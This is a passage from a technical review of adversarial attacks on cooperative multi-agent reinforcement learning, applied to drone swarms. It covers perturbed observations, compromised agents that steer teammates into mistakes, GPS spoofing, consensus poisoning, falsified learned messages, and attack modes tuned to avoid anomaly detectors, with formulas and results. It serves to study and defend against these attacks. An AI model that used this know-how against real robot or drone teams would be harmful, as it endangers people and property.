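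### Attacks that need less knowledge

An opponent in the field will rarely have a drone's network on hand. Two newer attacks do without it, in different ways.

The divide-and-conquer attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* needs only to read and alter the agents' observations, and does not use their actions or rewards. The adversary first records observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates. This works because cooperating agents see, or at least infer, much the same situation. The adversary then looks for small changes to all the observations that make the prediction as wrong as possible, so that the agents' observations no longer match.

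A thousand recorded steps were enough for the attack, while earlier methods needed millions. The experiments covered 22 tasks in which agents gather food on a grid, move shelves in a warehouse or fight StarCraft battles with up to 27 agents. The attack worked in all three settings and did the most damage in food tasks that require every agent to be in place at once. It remained strong when it reached at least half the agents.

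A second version works without reading anything, by adding a fixed pattern of small positive and negative changes to each agent's view. The patterns are orthogonal to one another, so the views drift apart in unrelated directions. This version often matched or beat the first in the food and warehouse tasks, but in several StarCraft battles it was hardly more effective than random noise.

Many attacked teams still finished their tasks, but late. In the worst case, an attack with a large budget made a food task take 226 per cent longer, while the smallest budget added about 11 per cent to the same task. Drones with half an hour of battery could not absorb the longer delay. The paper does not address how an adversary would get into the observations of several deployed agents at once, or whether anyone would notice. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the networks would need extensive access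 to read and rewrite the sensor data of half a team.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters one agent's observations at a time. At every step, a trained selector uses the state of the game to choose which agent to target and which harmful action to induce. To find a false observation that induces that action, the attack uses stand-in networks trained to imitate the agents from recordings of their observations and actions.

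Altering one agent's observations at a time, with the victim chosen to suit the moment, cut the team's win rate from 100 per cent to 0 in the smaller StarCraft and football tasks, and from 94 to 28 per cent in a battle of 27 agents against 30. In the large battle, altering all 27 agents' observations at once lowered the win rate only slightly further, to 23 per cent, while Lin and colleagues' method, which always attacks the same agent, left it at 47 per cent. Choosing which agent to attack at each moment therefore closed most of the gap between attacking one fixed agent and attacking all 27. Teams trained against a variety of attackers did little better, winning 29 per cent of the time in the large battle and never in the smaller tasks.

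The attack was also harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual actions and scored it by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if the detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. In the large battle, the detector scored 0.91 against an attack on all agents and 0.36 against the new method. It still scored between 0.57 and 0.71 in the six tasks with fewer agents, so a small drone team could still detect some of these attacks.

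Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but this is true only in the sense that the attacker has no access to the networks' internals. The selector learns by trial and error in the team's own environment, and during this training the attacker may control the victims' actions directly. An adversary would therefore need a good simulator of the team or a long period of undisturbed practice.

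### Unsafe behaviour with a normal score

All these attacks lower the team's score, so an operator who watches the score will eventually see that something is wrong. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) looked for attacks that leave the score unchanged. They targeted teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. This cost grows whenever the agents break a safety rule.

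Such teams resist. If one agent moves dangerously, the others move to make up for it. The attack therefore chooses the actions of the compromised agents together, on the assumption that the healthy agents respond as helpfully as they can:

max over a_M of min over v_U of Q( s, a_M, a_U + v_U ).

Here a_M is the actions of the compromised agents, a_U is the normal actions of the healthy ones, v_U is their limited corrections, and Q is a critic's estimate of future cost. In another version of the attack, Q estimates future reward instead, to keep the score high. As in the attack by Lin and colleagues, a second step finds observations that induce the chosen actions.

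One test used a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, with false observations for three of them. These are the results of the cost version for four ways of training the team:

| Training method | Safety cost: no attack / random noise / attack | Reward: no attack / random noise / attack |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 / 128.8 / 129.8 | 526.3 / 497.4 / 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 / 0.0 / 21.4 | 618.7 / 597.4 / 626.6 |
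| WCMASAC | 7.2 / 8.1 / 26.3 | 632.9 / 609.7 / 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 / 46.9 / 46.8 | 542.7 / 501.9 / 552.4 |

The attack raised the safety cost in every case, and the reward rose slightly. For two of the methods, random noise of the same size raised the safety cost just as much, but it also lowered the reward by 5 to 8 per cent, so the attack was better concealed. For the other two, the attack raised the safety cost a lot, while noise had almost no effect on it. A drone team with the same weakness might search every strip on time while its aircraft pass closer to each other than the rules allow.

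Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost in a single step. The bound is proportional to m²ε, where m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the largest change to any input, so doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it. The measured costs grew more slowly. With WCMASAC, attacks on one, two and three agents added 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 to the cost, which is closer to linear than quadratic growth. Larger input changes also did not always do more harm.

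This is a white-box attack, and with two compromised agents it took about 0.6 seconds of computing per step, whereas the pursuing quadrotors described earlier choose a new action every 0.1 seconds.

### When a different drone crashes

Teams that follow written rules have a similar weakness. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) simulated delivery flights past an obstacle with two well-known rule-based control methods. The simulated attacks falsified one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 m, which many detectors ignore because ordinary GPS positions can be that far off.

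In one of their examples, drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right when drone 4, which has a false position, drifts away from the group. The rules tell each drone to stay close to the others, so drone 5 is pulled towards drone 4 more strongly than it is pushed away from the obstacle. Drone 4 flies on, but drone 5 crashes. Drone 5's own sensors work, so an investigator who examined the wreck would find no fault.

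This crash happens because the first method, named after Vicsek, puts keeping formation above avoiding obstacles. The second, named after Olfati-Saber, puts avoiding obstacles first, which prevents this crash but makes others possible. For example, a drone hemmed in by its neighbours may stop in front of the obstacle and be hit by another drone.

Yao and colleagues built a search program to find such cases before a real flight. The figures show in what share of 100 simulated missions it found at least one:

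| Control method | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger teams did worse because they flew closer together. Random errors would rarely reveal the problem. With five drones, an error of 10 m and the Vicsek rules, an earlier version of the program found a weakness in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search found one in 8 per cent. These percentages measure how often a weakness exists for someone who knows the route, the obstacle and the control method, not how often an attack would succeed in the field.

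### Shared satellite positions

Zongo and colleagues' study comes closest to real drone traffic. In it, small delivery aircraft keep apart by broadcasting their satellite-derived positions. Each aircraft tracks the traffic by combining its own position with those its neighbours send, so if one source corrupts them all, every position it uses can be wrong at the same time.

The picture S is a table with one row for the aircraft itself and one for each of up to five neighbours. Each row holds six numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, speed, distance to the destination and last action. Once a second, the aircraft decides whether to slow down by 2.57 m/s, speed up by 2.57 m/s or keep its speed. With probability R, it sees a false picture Ξ instead of S. No entry in Ξ may differ from the true value by more than a limit κ, which is 60 m for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed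 and 5 degrees for heading. Zongo and colleagues based the 60 m limit on measured satellite positioning errors between tall buildings.

To find the worst false picture, they use the critic's estimate V of how well things will go from a given picture. For small changes, V is nearly linear:

V(Ξ) ≈ V(S) + Σ (∂V/∂Sᵢⱼ)(Ξᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ).

Each term of the sum can be minimised separately, by moving the entry as far as the limit allows in the direction that lowers V. This gives

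Ξ* = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S)),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The estimate falls by Σ κᵢⱼ |∂V/∂Sᵢⱼ|. In the previous section's linear example, the budget limited the disturbance as a whole. Here each entry has its own limit, and the adversary uses all of them in full. The formula needs one gradient calculation where other methods need a repeated search.

If V is smooth, the approximation error grows with the square of κ, but the critic in this study is piecewise linear. The formula is exact when all permitted pictures lie within one linear piece, though at 60 m they may often span several.

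The formula selects the false observation that would be worst if it were true, but that observation may not cause the worst action. An aircraft that sees a nonexistent danger may brake unnecessarily. An observation that hides a real danger could be worse, but this adversary does not search for one.

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy for the aircraft on true pictures and froze a copy of it. They then trained a new copy with false pictures, at values of R between 0 and 0.5. The frozen critic supplied the false pictures, so the adversary's targets did not shift while the policy learned. Rewards always depended on the true positions. One penalty discouraged the policy from acting differently on the true and the false picture, and another discouraged it from departing from the frozen policy when the picture was true.

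Both penalties were necessary. With only the first, aircraft came too close even when every picture was true. This makes sense because a policy that ignores all its observations is perfectly consistent. With only the second, results became much worse once R exceeded about 0.5.

The first penalty also leads to a guarantee. Let B be the average difference between the policy's actions on true and false pictures, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The expected loss of return is then at most

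γR / (1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B),

where Q_max is the largest value that any action can have. The bound is linear in R, so twice as many false pictures at most double it. But with γ = 0.99 the first factor is 99R. At R = 0.35, B has to be below about 0.0004 for the bound to be smaller than Q_max itself. It also limits the loss of return, not the number of collisions.

For that there are simulations, in which aircraft cruise at 20 m/s on two routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge. A near-collision means that two of them come within 100 m of each other. Averaged over 100 episodes for each value of R, the results were:

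| | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions stay close to zero up to | R ≈ 0.25 | R ≈ 0.35 |
| Near-collisions per episode at R = 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

The two policies were about equally safe when the pictures were true, so the extra training did not noticeably reduce safety in that case. The ordinary policy performed surprisingly well even when the pictures were false up to a quarter of the time.

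One reason is probably that, in the model, an aircraft's observation each second has an independent chance R of being false. Aircraft notice each other at 500 m, and at cruising speed they need at least ten seconds to come within 100 m. At R = 0.35, the chance that one aircraft gets ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000, so it nearly always gets a true one in time to correct its speed. At R = 0.95, the chance is 60 per cent. A spoofer who takes over a receiver and slowly shifts its reported position can falsify every observation in the same direction. Zongo and colleagues state that their model does not cover this and expect the advantage of the robust policy to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

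The paper names two more limits. It compares the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so the experiment shows that training with false pictures helps, but not that the paper's formula works better than other robust methods or than simply adding noise in training. In the experiment, all broadcasts also arrive without delays or losses.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) covers part of the gap, for a single drone. Its spoofing attack adapts to the drone's situation and shifts the measured position away from nearby obstacles, so the drone appears to have more room than it does. A policy trained on a different, gradient-based disturbance still flew steadily under this attack. This is encouraging for the kind of training Zongo and colleagues used, but a drone flying alone does not depend on positions broadcast by neighbours.

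## Can a hostile drone mislead the team by its behaviour alone?

In a StarCraft battle, a saboteur trained by Lin and colleagues sometimes lured its teammates along when it walked into the enemy. The teammates saw a real team member where it actually was, and their policies led them to follow it.

A compromised drone can lie by radio, but it can also mislead the team through its behaviour alone. Suppose an opponent controls drone 3 in the woodland search. The drone reports truthfully, but it wastes its battery and breaks off its search at a point equally far from drones 2 and 4, while both are flying away from that point. Each neighbour knows its own position at once but learns the other's with a delay, so each calculates that the other is slightly nearer to the point and leaves the strip to it. When the same failure happened by accident, the delay had to be long enough to hide a 100 m difference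 between the neighbours' distances. Here a delay of one second, or 14 m of flight, is enough.

### Outsiders and members

The hostile aircraft may be an outsider flying near the team or a compromised member. An outsider can influence the drones only through their policies' response to unfamiliar aircraft, and they usually just keep clear. The pursuing quadrotors described earlier would detect it as another obstacle in the laser grid. An outsider can still force drones off course or block a gap, and some testing programs search for flight paths that disturb a swarm in this way.

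A compromised team member has more influence than an outside drone because its teammates predict its path, leave room for it and rely on it to do its share. It can also do damage by not doing that share. Experiments with compromised members therefore mix the effect of losing one member's work with the effect of misleading the others.

Research on such behaviour began with opponents rather than teammates. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while a blocker trained only to beat this particular runner won 86 per cent. The specially trained blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

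Gleave and colleagues tested whether the sight of the blocker caused the falls by replacing the runner's view of it with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the contorted blocker 99 per cent of the time, though it did worse than before against the normal one. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of their games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

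Training the runner further against the contorted blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. But a new blocker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first originally had. It won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have stopped blockers from confusing the runner and left them only physical obstruction.

The method worked much less well in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where the adversary's body supplied 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. The two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the number of inputs matters. If it does, drones may be harder to confuse, because a drone often appears to others as only a few numbers, such as the six per neighbour in Zongo and colleagues' traffic picture.

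### One compromised member

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to cooperative teams. The attacker controlled one agent's actions in three simulated tasks. The most harmful attack cut the team's reward by 33 per cent when three agents had to cover three landmarks, by 87 per cent when two agents had to keep an opponent from learning which landmark was the target, and by 89.6 per cent in a three-against-three StarCraft battle.

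One of the four attacks tries to change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible. It earns the reward

Σₜ γᵗ KL( p(a₋ₘ | aₘ, s) ‖ p(a₋ₘ | aₘ*, s) ),

where aₘ is the action the compromised agent would normally take, aₘ* is the one the attacker substitutes, and p(a₋ₘ | …) is the probability of the teammates' actions in response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the reward is high when the substitute action leads teammates to act very differently. An attacker without access to the teammates' policies first watches the team and trains networks to imitate them.

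In the landmark task, the team normally kept 1.61 landmarks covered on average. These are the averages under attack, for an attacker who knows the policies:

| Attack | Active in 25% of steps | Active in every step |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Altered actions when the agent strongly prefers one action | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| Actions that minimise the team's reward | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| Actions that most change teammates' behaviour | 1.01 | 0.49 |

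If the compromised agent had left and the other two had carried on normally, the team should have kept about two-thirds of its coverage, or 1.07 landmarks. With the attack active in every step, coverage fell to about half a landmark, so the teammates must have lost much of their own effectiveness. Random actions reduced coverage as much as any planned attack, but planning made a difference when the attacker acted rarely. With the last attack active in a quarter of the steps, coverage was already slightly below 1.07 landmarks.

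Replays show that one way the compromised agent misled a teammate was to leave its own landmark just before the teammate reached another one. The teammate then stopped between two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

The larger losses in StarCraft are less informative about deception. Under most of the attacks, the compromised agent ran away until its teammates were dead, and going without one fighter's help was probably enough to lose the battle, as in Lin and colleagues' evenly matched one.

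### Steering teammates towards a joint mistake

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack in which one agent misleads its teammates. Minority influence is a term from social psychology for a few people swaying a majority. The attacker cannot choose which agent it controls and does not know the teammates' networks or rewards. It trains in a simulator, where it can see the full state, then acts only on its own observations.

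The attacker needs an estimate of how its actions affect the others, so it trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. A common measure of the link between two agents is mutual information:

I = H(aᵢ′ | s, a_T) − H(aᵢ′ | s, a_T, a_A).

Here aᵢ′ is teammate i's next action, a_T is the teammates' current actions, a_A is the attacker's current action, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is high if knowing the attacker's action makes the teammate's next action easier to predict.

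This measure has a drawback for an attacker because it counts influence in both directions. Only the attacker's policy can change, so the easiest way for the attacker to raise the measure is to fit in with its teammates, which does no harm. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term, leaving the uncertainty about the teammate's next action, averaged over the actions the attacker might take. They call this one-way influence, though a teammate may also be undecided for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

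Making teammates undecided does not necessarily harm the team, so the attack then sets specific targets for their actions. A second learning agent, which sees the whole state during training, proposes an action for each teammate. It learns by trial and error which combinations of actions hurt the team most, among those the attacker can bring about. It proposes definite actions for teammates that respond strongly to the attacker. Its proposals for those that hardly respond are vaguer and mainly steer them away from their best action.

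The attacker learns from the combined reward

r = r_A + λ Σᵢ d( p̄ᵢ , targetᵢ ),

where r_A is its reward for harming the team, p̄ᵢ is the averaged prediction for teammate i, d measures how well that prediction matches the target, and λ sets the weight of the second part. After training, the attacker no longer needs the prediction network or the second agent.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents move the joints of one simulated robot. The attack did more damage than the competing methods in 10 of the 12. Both parts of the design contributed to the damage. Restoring the dropped term made the attack on one of the simulated robots less damaging than the older method of Gleave and colleagues, which rewards only harm.

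In a battle of 10 agents against 11, the teammates' behaviour matched the attacker's targets. The attacker drew some of them off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups, and the first faced the full enemy force alone. The remaining agents spread their fire over many enemies. A missing fighter would not by itself explain this pattern, so the pattern is better evidence of deception than a lower win rate.

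### Ten robots on a floor

The same attack also worked on physical robots, though the test used small wheeled e-puck2 robots rather than aircraft. Ten robots had to gather in one place on an indoor floor. One of them ran the hostile policy, which was trained in simulation and stayed fixed during the trial. Li and colleagues ran their attack and each competing attack ten times, and theirs left the robots significantly further apart than any other.

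Under the other attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the remaining nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot joined the hostile robot, while the other eight still gathered. This confirms that behaviour alone can mislead a real machine, but only one of the nine was misled. Drones also move faster than these ground robots and in three dimensions, and a wrong decision can cause a collision rather than just leave a drone in the wrong place.

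### Several attackers working together

An opponent who can compromise one drone may be able to compromise several. Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, compare three ways for such agents to cooperate:

- In the collective mode, the compromised agents pool their observations and attack at every step.
- In the disguised mode, they also pool their observations, but attack only at moments when a trained predictor expects a high gain. Otherwise they follow the normal policy.
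- In the spied mode, each agent decides separately. Those with little to gain at that moment behave normally and pass on what they see, while the others disrupt.

Niu and colleagues rate an attack by a weighted score, αD + βS − γC, where D is the damage, S is how hard the attack is to detect and C is its cost. They prove that each mode can score at least as high as the one before. This follows almost directly from the definition, since leaving out attacks that lower the score must raise it. Experiments are needed to measure how large the differences are.

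The experiments used four StarCraft maps, with two to four attackers in teams of eight to ten. The collective mode did the most damage in all 12 combinations, but it beat the best attack without cooperation by only a small margin, from less than 0.1 to about 6.5 per cent. Pooling observations helped most on maps with several types of fighter.

Niu and colleagues measured how visible the attackers were by running a detector that flags unusual actions and counting its alarms about them per time step. In every combination, the collective mode caused the most alarms of the three modes and the spied mode the fewest. The table shows results for four attackers on two maps and includes IMAP, an earlier method whose attackers act independently. Damage is measured as the attackers' reward, which cannot be converted into games lost.

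| Attack | Mixed map, 10 units against 9: damage / alarms per step | MMM map: damage / alarms per step |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP, no cooperation | 18.24 / 2.03 | 18.80 / 1.72 |
| Collective | 19.41 / 2.17 | 19.16 / 3.03 |
| Disguised | 18.93 / 1.92 | 18.91 / 2.29 |
| Spied | 18.57 / 1.45 | 18.62 / 2.07 |

The spied mode did more damage than IMAP and was harder to detect on the mixed map, but the reverse was true on the MMM map, so dividing the roles does not always help.

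The modes that raise fewer alarms per step also work more slowly, which gives the team more time to notice the attack. On the MMM map with four attackers, a game lasted about 50 steps under the collective mode and 96 under the spied mode. Multiplying these lengths by the alarms per step gives roughly 150 alarms per game for the collective mode and 200 for the spied mode.

The attackers still gained from choosing when to strike. When they struck at random moments instead, about as often as in the disguised mode, they caused about as many alarms but did less damage. In the woodland search, an attacker would choose handovers.

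These results do not apply directly to drones. In StarCraft, an early loss of fighters decides the battle, whereas a search team can send another drone over the same ground. The attackers also made up a fifth to a half of each team, which is a large share for an opponent to compromise.

### Sabotage or clumsiness

Liu and colleagues note that an agent may behave oddly because of an attack or because it lacks information. A drone's action depends on its own history, which its teammates do not have. If drone 3 turns back early, it may have seen a power line that the others missed. Teammates can judge its behaviour only if they know what it was supposed to do and roughly what it could see.

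Unlike sabotage, a fault does not depend on what would hurt the team. Suppose that handovers take up a tenth of the mission, a faulty drone breaks off at a random moment, and a hostile one always breaks off during a handover. Each break-off during a handover makes sabotage ten times more likely relative to a fault. If there are 1,000 faulty drones for every hostile one, the two explanations become equally likely after three such events. This test therefore cannot catch a hostile drone that strikes only once, and one that sometimes breaks off at harmless moments can go undetected for longer.

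When a team must decide immediately whether to trust a drone, it may not matter whether the drone is faulty or malicious. *BARD-MARL* (2026), a detection method for networks of traffic signals, looks for agents that the others should no longer trust and does not try to separate faulty ones from malicious ones.

Even then, a detector can flag the wrong agent. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors how sharply each agent's policy reacts to tiny changes in its observation, and flags the first agent whose sensitivity leaves its normal range. In one episode, an attack disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm, at step 7, was for agent 1. Agent 1 had not been attacked and was merely more sensitive to agent 3's behaviour.

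A second stage uses the critics from training to trace which teammate's actions influenced the flagged agent most. Together, the two stages identified the true source in 88.2 to 99.4 per cent of episodes, depending on the task and the training algorithm. The method assumes a single source, which would not hold if attackers colluded. It also needs the critics, which drones do not normally carry in flight.

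A compromised drone can be a threat even if it has done no harm so far. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies agents that secretly replace their assigned actions. Filtering messages does not help against these agents, because their actions do the damage. The team sees its plans and the results, but not what the compromised agent did.

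Sun and Wang construct two situations in which the compromised agent behaves identically and the team's records are identical, but the team needs a different plan in each to guard against the worst the agent could do. The team cannot work out from its records which plan it needs, even if it knows which agent is compromised. Whatever method it uses to choose, it will pick the unsafe plan at least half the time on average in one of the two situations.

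Drones that can watch one another have more information than this model allows. The theorem also assumes that the attacker holds back. If the compromised agent always does as much damage as it can, the team can learn from the results how bad that damage is and plan for it.

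## How can blocked, delayed or falsified messages break coordination?

The drones in the woodland search exchange very little information. Each broadcasts its position once a second, and occasionally one reports that its battery is weak or that it is taking over a strip. An opponent who interferes with these messages can break the team's coordination without flying any aircraft or controlling any of the team's drones.

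### Four kinds of interference

*Blocking* stops a message from arriving, usually because jamming drowns out the radio signal. *Delaying* makes it arrive late, and *altering* changes its content on the way. *Inserting* adds a message that no teammate sent at that moment, either made up or recorded from a genuine one.

| | Task allocation | Handover | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | drones don't learn who has taken which strip, so two may search the same one | the battery report never arrives, and nobody takes over | a neighbour vanishes from the map or stays at its last known position |
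| Delaying | drones compute assignments from different information | each neighbour leaves the strip to the other, as drones 2 and 4 did | a neighbour appears 14 m behind its true position for every second of delay |
| Altering | a false battery level or bid sends the wrong drone | the new drone starts at the wrong place and leaves a gap | a drone may steer towards its neighbour to avoid it |
| Inserting | a false claim to a strip keeps all the drones out | a false battery report pulls a healthy drone off its own strip | drones brake or swerve for an aircraft that does not exist |

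Blocking is the easiest of the four attacks to notice, because a drone that expects a position every second can tell when one is missing. It can then keep farther away from the silent drone and, after a while, treat that drone's strip as free. A false claim to a strip is harder to notice because no expected message is missing.

Delay does little harm to collision avoidance while the drones fly straight, since a receiver can extend the sender's last known path. But if a drone reverses at the end of its strip just after sending its position, a neighbour that extends the old path for five seconds will misplace it by about 140 m.

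### Three messages out of 9,000

In a 30-minute mission, the five drones each broadcast their position once a second, making 9,000 broadcasts in total. If the radio loses 1 per cent of messages at random, about 90 positions go missing, which hardly matters because the next one follows a second later. Suppose that drone 3 also sends its battery report three times to be safe, and that its neighbours take over only when they receive it. The chance that a neighbour misses all three copies is 0.01³, or one in a million.

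An opponent who blocks those three copies leaves the rest of strip 3 unsearched but removes only about 0.03 per cent of the traffic, so an alarm based on the overall loss rate would miss the attack. Random loss would have to reach 79 per cent to block all three copies half the time, since 0.79³ is about 0.5.

The calculation somewhat overstates the radio's reliability. Real losses come in bursts, such as when a drone flies behind a ridge, so three copies sent in quick succession often disappear together. The opponent also has to recognise the battery report to block it. Encryption hides the report's content, but the opponent can still notice a transmission outside the regular rhythm unless the drones send messages of equal length at fixed times. If each drone keeps renewing its claims, as in Horaira's formation method, the opponent has to keep blocking them.

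### Averaging towards a false value

Suppose five drones have to agree on an altitude. In each round, every drone broadcasts its current value and replaces it with the average of all five. Four honest drones start at 100, 102, 104 and 106 m, while a compromised one always reports 150 m. If m is the average of the honest drones' values, the next round gives

m′ = (4m + 150) / 5, so 150 − m′ = 0.8 × (150 − m).

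The gap between the honest average and 150 m starts at 47 m and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each round:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average (m) | 103.0 | 112.4 | 119.9 | 125.9 | 134.6 | 145.0 |

From the first round on, all four honest drones hold the same value, so comparing their altitudes would not reveal the attack, even as they climbed together through a height limit of, for example, 120 m. If the compromised drone fell silent after round 10, they would stay at about 145 m, because averaging does not preserve their starting altitude. A larger team only slows the drift. With 19 honest drones and one compromised drone, the gap to the false value shrinks by a factor of 0.95 each round and halves about every 14 rounds.

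A Byzantine drone can also split the team. If it reports 150 m to two of the honest drones and 50 m to the other two, the two pairs are 20 m apart from the end of the first round onward and settle at 110 m and 90 m.

Adding radio links does not solve the problem of falsified messages, because the extra links also carry false values to more drones. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) found that ordinary consensus failed in a drone formation with misbehaving members even though the network stayed well connected.

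Agreement is still possible in principle, because five drones with one liar satisfy the two-thirds rule. But *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) points out that the rule guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. Plain averaging is not suitable, but discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging would keep the honest drones between 100 and 106 m.

If some drones can reach each other only through relays, the number of liars must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of drones whose removal would split the network. To cope with one liar, the network must therefore stay connected after losing any two drones.

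### Messages whose meaning the agents learn

When a message reports an altitude, the receiver knows what the number means and can check it against physics or its own instruments. Many teams trained by reinforcement learning instead learn what to send. Their messages are lists of numbers or bits that mean something only because the receivers learn to act on them.

Such training can make a receiver's network oversensitive to messages. All the messages in training come from honest teammates, so training rewards the network for relying on them and does not teach it to discount false ones. The network also sees only the messages its teammates tend to send, so training does not determine how it reacts to others. Plausibility checks are hard to write because the messages are lists of numbers without a known meaning.

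*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu et al., 2021) studied agents that share intermediate results of their neural networks. A barely noticeable change to one message could severely degrade performance, though the effect shrank as the number of honest agents grew. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2021) showed that a single self-interested agent can learn to send manipulative messages and do much better than the cooperative agents around it.

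More recent results show that an attack may need little skill. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) tested two methods by which agents learn when and with whom to communicate. With one, T2MAC, a team of nine won 81.2 per cent of its StarCraft battles. An attacker trained to send the most harmful messages cut this to 27.8 per cent, and random messages within the valid range cut it almost as far, to 32.1 per cent. In a traffic task, random messages did slightly more damage than the trained attacker.

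### Teams that rely on few channels

The same study found that agents use their learned channels (the links between pairs of agents) unevenly. In the StarCraft team, the busiest channel was almost six times as active as the quietest. Such a team resembles the one with three relay drones, except that nobody planned for the important links, and it may be that nobody knows which they are.

The study trains an adversary to find the channels that matter most. The adversary earns reward for lowering the team's performance and loses some for each channel it blocks, so it learns to block only the most important few. The team then trains further against it. Afterwards, the busiest channel was less than three times as active as the quietest, and the team won 60.4 per cent of its battles while the trained adversary was blocking channels, instead of 27.8 per cent. It also did slightly better without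 an attack, winning 83.7 per cent.

This suggests that relying on few channels makes a team fragile, but the improvement may have another cause. The further training spread the traffic more evenly, but it also gave the team practice with missing messages, which training with random message loss would provide too. The final tests used false messages rather than blocked ones, so the benefit did carry over to a different kind of interference.

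### Counterfeit messages from an outside observer

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker can learn to falsify messages from recordings alone. The recordings show what the agents observed, sent and did. The attacker has no access to the agents' networks or rewards and does not practise on the team.

The attacker first trains a stand-in for each agent that imitates its recorded behaviour. It then infers the team's goals from the assumption that a trained team mostly does what is good for it. An action that the stand-ins consider likely must be a good one, so the attacker's own reward is high when the agents do something unlikely:

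r = −(1/N) Σⱼ log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ, mⱼ),

where π̂ⱼ is the stand-in for agent j, aⱼ its action, oⱼ its observation and mⱼ the messages it receives. A critic trained on this reward estimates the long-term effect of each action, because one unusual move may do no harm.

Finally, the attacker learns which bits to change in the agents' 16-bit messages. For each bit m it chooses a number δ, and the altered bit is

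m′ = δ(1 − m) + (1 − δ)m.

The bit flips when δ = 1 and stays the same when δ = 0. Because the formula also works for values in between, the attacker can improve its choices in small steps. A penalty for each flip limits the number of changes. In one task, this method flipped 7.5 per cent of the bits, while an attacker that wrote whole new messages changed 38.7 per cent and did less damage per flipped bit.

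In the first of three tasks, some robots have to catch a moving target that only their teammates can see. In the second, any robot close to the target can see it. In the third, one robot tells another which coloured goal to drive to. Wu and colleagues compared their attack, which chooses which bits to flip, with flipping the same number of bits at random. In simulations of the second task, random flips had almost no effect because the robots could also use their own observations, but the attack made robots ignore a target they could see.

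The physical tests used miniature wheeled robots on a table of 130 by 90 cm, with three episodes per setting. These are the results per robot:

| Task | Reward: chosen flips / random flips | Contact with the target: chosen flips / random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Blind pursuit | −0.71 / −0.18 | 0.05 / 0.29 |
| Pursuit with short-range sight | −0.78 / −0.02 | 0.00 / 0.20 |
| Coloured goals | −0.43 / −0.21 | 0.00 / 0.34 |

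The values for the second task are averages of the individual robots' results, because the paper's summary lists the first task's attack figures for both tasks, apparently by mistake.

The paper's headline result is that the attack reduced the robots' reward by 201 per cent. This figure, like the 465 per cent reported for the simulations, compares the chosen flips with random ones, not with an undisturbed team. Percentages are also a poor way to compare these rewards. In the second task, the reward under random flips is so close to zero that the percentage reduction runs into the thousands. The reductions in the first and third tasks are 294 and 105 per cent, which alone average to 200. It is therefore hard to see how the published average could cover all three tasks, as it supposedly does.

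Contacts with the target are easier to interpret. The robots sometimes reached it despite random errors, but almost never did when the attacker chose the errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that chosen errors do more harm than random ones, at least when the robots have no defences and the attacker has recorded everything they saw and sent.

### Which message, which victim, which moment

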